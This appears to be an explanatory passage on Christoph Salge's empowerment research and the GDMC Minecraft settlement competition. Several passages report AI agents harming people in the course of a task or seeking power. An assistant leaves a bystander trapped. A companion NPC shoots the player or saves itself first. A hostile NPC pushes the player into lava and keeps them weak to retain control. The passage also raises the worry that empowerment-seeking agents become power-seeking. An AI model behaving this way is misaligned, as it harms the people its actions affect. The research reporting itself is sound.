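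The percentages don't show how much bystanders lost, because the paper's definition counts any loss, however small. Some of the losses were failures to help. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user, whereas an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let them out.

Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the assistant raise both people's empowerment, weighted equally, in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. This change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person, and with more bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

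Disempowerment in a broader sense already happens with commercial assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real use, found that severe cases were a small percentage of conversations, but that thousands of potentially disempowering conversations took place every day. It warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may weaken people's ability to act for themselves in the long term. A measure of empowerment that looks only a few steps ahead could miss this harm.

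### Salge's views on AI risk

Salge's main public comments on AI risk date from 2017. When Quanta Magazine asked him that November whether runaway AI worried him, he said he was "a bit on the fence" and unsure how likely it was to happen soon. In the short term he was more concerned about jobs, privacy, the possible loss of democracy and machines making decisions for people, such as an AI that controls which medical treatments someone can have.

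Salge also worried about safety measures that go too far. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior*, a statement from the journal's publisher on 18 July 2017, he said that people don't want to be "oppressively protected" by robots that minimise every chance of harm. He told Quanta that the robots in one of Asimov's books end up putting everyone in safe containers, and that he would prefer machines that keep increasing what people can do.

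An obvious worry about Salge's proposal, raised in the interview, is that a machine that seeks empowerment might become powerful and pursue only its own interests. Salge's answer was to make it look after a human partner's empowerment as well. Ellis and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be "a general power-seeking agent", and their method leaves out the assistant's own empowerment. Salge and Polani include it, so the safety of their version depends on the balance between the robot's empowerment and the person's, which they had not settled.

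## Research on game characters and generated worlds

Salge's fellowship project, INTERCOGAM, was meant to apply measures like empowerment in another way, to score computer-generated games. Programs can generate new game rules much faster than people can try them out. An evolutionary search can keep the best candidates and vary them, but it needs a score for each game, and nobody has a general formula for fun. According to CORDIS, Salge planned to look for one based on intrinsic motivation. The project would match ideas from psychology and game design, such as challenge, to existing or new measures. People would then play the generated games and rate the experience, to test whether the measures captured what motivates players.

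*Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (2017), an exploratory study by Guckelsberger, Salge, Gow and Cairns, addressed part of this plan. It suggested that empowerment is closely related to causal efficacy, a player's sense of having an effect on the game, and less directly to challenge, involvement and emotion. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues call that study preliminary in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018). The 2018 paper, a paper on a hostile game character and a paper on a *Minecraft* competition all acknowledge the INTERCOGAM grant, but none of the three tests generated game rules on players.

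### A companion without a script

A non-player character (NPC) is a character in a game that the computer controls. Designers usually write its behaviour by hand, so it copes badly with a player who does something unexpected or a level that no designer has seen. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton built a companion for a simple dungeon game without scripting how it should help. On each turn it chose the action with the highest expected value of

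a × (own empowerment) + b × (player's empowerment) + c × (transfer empowerment)

where the designer sets the weights a, b and c. Transfer empowerment here runs from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the opposite direction from the one in the robot proposal. It gives the companion a reason to stay where it can affect the player.

The companion kept doorways clear, since blocking one cuts off everything behind it and reduces the player's options. It followed the player and killed attackers, but saved itself first. A dead companion can't help anyone, but a player who is about to die may still find this behaviour selfish.

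At first the companion acted afraid of the player because it predicted that the player might attack it. The team had to add a "trust" assumption that the player would not. The companion also sometimes shot the player. In many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can, so over a short time horizon being shot did not reduce the player's options.

The team's repair for the second mistake was to make wounded characters less reliable in the companion's calculations. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, reused this rule. An action works as normal with probability

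γ = current health ÷ maximum health

and otherwise does nothing. Take a character on an open floor that can stay put or move in four directions. At full health its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. At half health every move fails half the time, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit, so shooting the player now has a cost.

The health rule and the trust assumption are both repairs that add knowledge about the game to a method that was supposed to need very little. Guckelsberger and colleagues point out that the health rule would be unnecessary if the NPC looked far enough ahead to see that lost health can lead to death. The trust assumption is harder to remove because an NPC can't tell from a game's rules whether a player is friendly.

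### Turning the companion into an enemy

In the 2018 paper, the weight on the player's empowerment became negative. By default, the new NPC looked three steps ahead and weighted its own empowerment at 0.5, the player's at −0.5 and transfer empowerment at 0.1.

With a ranged attack, this NPC stayed in its half of a divided arena and shot the player only when the player entered that half. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this character an opportunist. When the NPC gave a weight of −1 to the player's empowerment and little or no weight to its own, it chased the player, and they call this version a daredevil.

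They then moved the fight to a platform surrounded by lava. An NPC that could only walk got in the player's way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. When the researchers also let it heal the player, it still pushed the player in, but healed them whenever they were close to death, leaving them too weak to get back to the platform. Keeping the player alive added to the NPC's own empowerment because it could still control them, while the player's empowerment stayed low. When the researchers reduced the weight on the NPC's own empowerment, it let the player die.

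In another level, the NPC stood behind a wall, next to floor tiles that fired distant turrets. It stepped on the right tiles to hit the player, although nobody had told it what they did. Once the player came near, it usually left the tiles and attacked directly, but when it had only half its health, it kept its distance.

These are good demonstrations that one rule can make use of very different abilities, but weak evidence about whether such an enemy is fun to fight. The experimenters controlled the player themselves and chose combinations of features that produced the biggest differences in behaviour. The NPC's calculations also treated the player's actions as random, so walking into lava counted as being as likely as staying on the platform, which is unrealistic for a competent player. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest modelling the player as seeking empowerment instead, and they left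 tests of player experience for later.

### Calculating empowerment faster

Checking every possible sequence of actions is too slow for most games. Salge's earlier block-building agents sampled sequences at random to estimate how many states they could reach, but this works badly when the way to a large area is narrow. For example, an agent may need to take four exact steps to cross a bridge, and very few random sequences will contain them.

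The 2018 tree-search method spends more of its effort on promising first moves. It builds a tree of possible futures and records which different states it has reached through each branch. To decide where to look next, it picks the branch with the highest value of

(states found ÷ visits) + 0.01 × √(log(total visits) ÷ visits)

The first part favours branches that keep leading to new states, and the second favours branches the search has explored less. When time runs out, the agent chooses whichever first move led to the most states.

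Salge and colleagues tried three additions to this. The first gives a branch extra credit for states that neighbouring branches have not reached. The second counts the states an agent passes through as well as its final state. The third tries every possible action at the last step.

They compared the versions in 1,000 small random worlds, using four-step sequences so that they could calculate the exact answer. The exact calculation took 22,621 simulated actions per world. When they allowed only a tiny fraction of that number, random sampling and the plain tree search found the best move about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. The versions that tried every possible final action did best. With nearly the full number of simulated actions, random sampling was much more competitive.

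The harder test put an agent on a small platform in lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. With twelve actions to choose from at each step, there are about 62 billion ten-step sequences, but the agent could simulate at most 10,000 actions. The version with all three additions started towards the bridge in 52% of runs, compared with 2% for random sampling and about 8% expected from picking an action blindly. The plain tree search stayed below 5%, so most of the improvement came from the additions.

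Even the best version missed the bridge almost half the time. The method also needs a complete model of the world, and that world can't involve chance. Needing a model is less of a problem in games than in robotics, because the game's own code can serve as the model, but many games involve chance.

### The Minecraft competition

In 2018, Salge and colleagues at New York University launched a competition in which entrants write a program that builds a settlement in *Minecraft*, a game whose world consists of cubes that players can dig up and stack. The program has to work on a map that its author has never seen. People judge how good the settlements are, without using a formula.

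In *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)*, Salge, Canaan and colleagues (2018) argue that procedural content generation, the making of game content by algorithm, often ignores its surroundings. *Minecraft*'s own village generator can put a church on a slope with its door several blocks above the ground. The parts of generated content also tend to have little to do with each other. If an object has six features with ten options each, a game can advertise a million different objects, but a player may feel there are only about 60. A settlement needs to suit its landscape and have roads, houses and an apparent history that fit together.

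Under the original rules, a program had to finish without human help in roughly ten minutes on an ordinary PC. The organisers ran each one on the same three maps and sent the results to judges without the entrants' names. Judges walk through the settlements and give 0 to 10 points in each of four categories:

- **Adaptability:** whether the settlement suits the terrain and uses local materials.
- **Functionality:** whether players can get around, find food and stay safe.
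- **Narrative:** whether the place suggests who lives there and how it grew.
- **Aesthetics:** whether it looks good and consistent.

A 5 means a judge would not be surprised to learn that an untrained person had built it. Scores from 6 to 9 are for expert human work, possibly by a team over a long period, and a 10 is for work that would be surprising even from a dedicated group of experts.

Four programs entered the first round. *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2020) gives their average scores from eight judges.

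| Entrant | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filip Skwarski | 5.42 | 4.71 | 3.17 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Rafael Fritsch | 2.81 | 3.25 | 2.46 | 3.79 | 3.08 |
| Adrian Brightmoore | 2.33 | 2.21 | 2.13 | 3.54 | 2.55 |
| Shaofang Ye and Changxing Cao | 0.96 | 2.96 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 2.20 |

Skwarski's program added buildings one at a time. For each, it tried 5,000 random positions and compared how flat the ground was, how well the building suited its neighbours and how far it was from them. It then laid a road to the nearest building, avoiding slopes that a player couldn't climb. Fritsch's program built with whatever wood and stone was common nearby, but packed the houses so tightly that Salge and colleagues compare the result to a slum. Brightmoore reused large buildings from a project on historic London and didn't connect them with roads.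 Ye and Cao's program flattened the whole site first, which explains its score for adaptability.

None of the four dealt well with water. Some settlements had a river through the middle and no bridge, and at least one house had a door that opened into the water. The organisers also thought nobody had really attempted narrative, so they added an optional Chronicle Challenge for the second round. A program that enters it must also write a book about its settlement, and the text should be specific enough that it would be wrong for any other settlement.

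### The case for and against human judges

The main argument for human judges is that nobody knows what to measure instead. A program could measure how varied the blocks are, for example, but perfect regularity and complete randomness both make bad towns. Any fixed formula would also give entrants a reason to aim for a high score rather than a good settlement. This problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

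Judges can also notice things the organisers didn't think to ask about. In 2021 Salge and colleagues published reflections from judges, entrants and organisers, many of whom valued the written comments more than the scores. Complaints about missing bridges and dark streets led later entrants to fix these problems. While judging live on video, Tommy Thompson apologised for smashing a generated house, then realised that it probably didn't matter. The organisers wondered whether the urge to protect a building could measure how human it seems.

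The judges in the first round agreed reasonably well. Seven of the eight chose the same winner, and the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.51. That is only moderate agreement between two people, but if the judges' errors are independent, the average of all eight ratings has a reliability of about 0.89 by the standard formula for pooled ratings.

Even when the judges agree, they may be scoring the wrong things. Hervé, one of the organisers, noticed that settlements with high marks for aesthetics tended to score well overall, and suspected that looks were influencing the marks for functionality. Some judges also know *Minecraft* much better than others. Boats on ice are one of the fastest ways to travel in the game, so an expert might admire an ice road that a newcomer would think absurd. In *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt later analysed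 the judges' comments from 2018 to 2020 and identified the settlement's usability as a core criterion.

Judges' time is limited, so they inspect only three settlements per program. A generator that picks at random between two centrepieces therefore has a one-in-eight chance of never showing them the better one. Tristan Smith, a judge, argued that such a small sample rewards programs that do one thing reliably and discourages variety. Entrants also copied features from earlier winners, and some judges grew tired of seeing the same tower blocks. Entrants can aim at the judges' tastes, so human judging hasn't removed Goodhart's problem.

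Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2022) make a different criticism in *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation*, saying that the buildings in this line of research often come from fixed rules, with little emphasis on creativity. Their system evolves buildings to be unlike those it has already made. The criticism is fair for many individual buildings, but novelty alone would not produce a town that suits the terrain around it, such as a river.

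Comparing scores from different years is especially difficult because the task has changed. GDMC's *Settlement Generation Challenge 2019* reports that judges saw obvious improvement in the second round, and entries rose from 4 in 2018 to 6 in 2019 and 11 in 2020. But according to GDMC's *Settlement Generation Challenge 2021*, that year's maps already contained structures, which programs could keep, alter or destroy.

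The scale has problems too. Quinn Kybartas, another judge, called the step from an untrained builder at 5 to a team of experts at 6 "bizarre". Michael Cook, also a judge, wrote in the 2021 reflections that he did not expect to use the top half of the scale for a very long time, yet the 2024 winner averaged 6.10. The programs have probably improved a great deal, but the judges may also have become more generous. The organisers could check this by having judges score old settlements, which are already published, alongside new ones.

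### Recent rounds and language models

The 2024 winner, Frightful Hobgoblin, simulates villagers who gather materials and build with them, while the trees they cut down grow back. Players can watch a replay of the town growing. Salge and his co-founders had suggested this kind of simulation in 2018 as a way to give a settlement a real history. It seems to have worked, because the program's highest score was 7.11 for narrative, the first winner's weakest category. GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition* lists five entries, and none of the teams' descriptions mentions a language model. The teams used simulation, image filters, route-finding and rules for fitting pieces together.

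Salge was still running the competition in 2025. The call for that year's round, IEEE Conference on Games' *GDMC*, lists him first among seven organisers. They predicted that language models might produce interesting results in the Chronicle Challenge, where the difficulty is making a text match the world around it. The 2026 round had a deadline of 1 July. Its organisers, who aren't named in the announcement, IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions*, allowed any AI approach and kept human judges.

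There is little evidence on how well language models have done. Game Industry Library's *generative design in minecraft in 2026*, an unsigned summary from before the 2026 round ended, reports that modern generative models had done poorly with the judges and that most entrants still used older methods. It also reports that language models were being used to write the chronicles. The summary gives no scores or examples, but its account fits the 2024 entries.

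Outside the competition, AI models now build far more ambitious things in *Minecraft*. Sakana AI's *Dreaming in Voxels* describes a project with New York University that trained models on billions of cubes to generate playable worlds. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть возвела копию Нью-Йорка в Minecraft за несколько минут* reports that Higgsfield AI used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a copy of New York in the game within minutes. The poor results of earlier generative models are therefore no longer a good guide to what a current one could do in the competition, although copying a famous city is a different task from fitting a village to an unfamiliar hillside.
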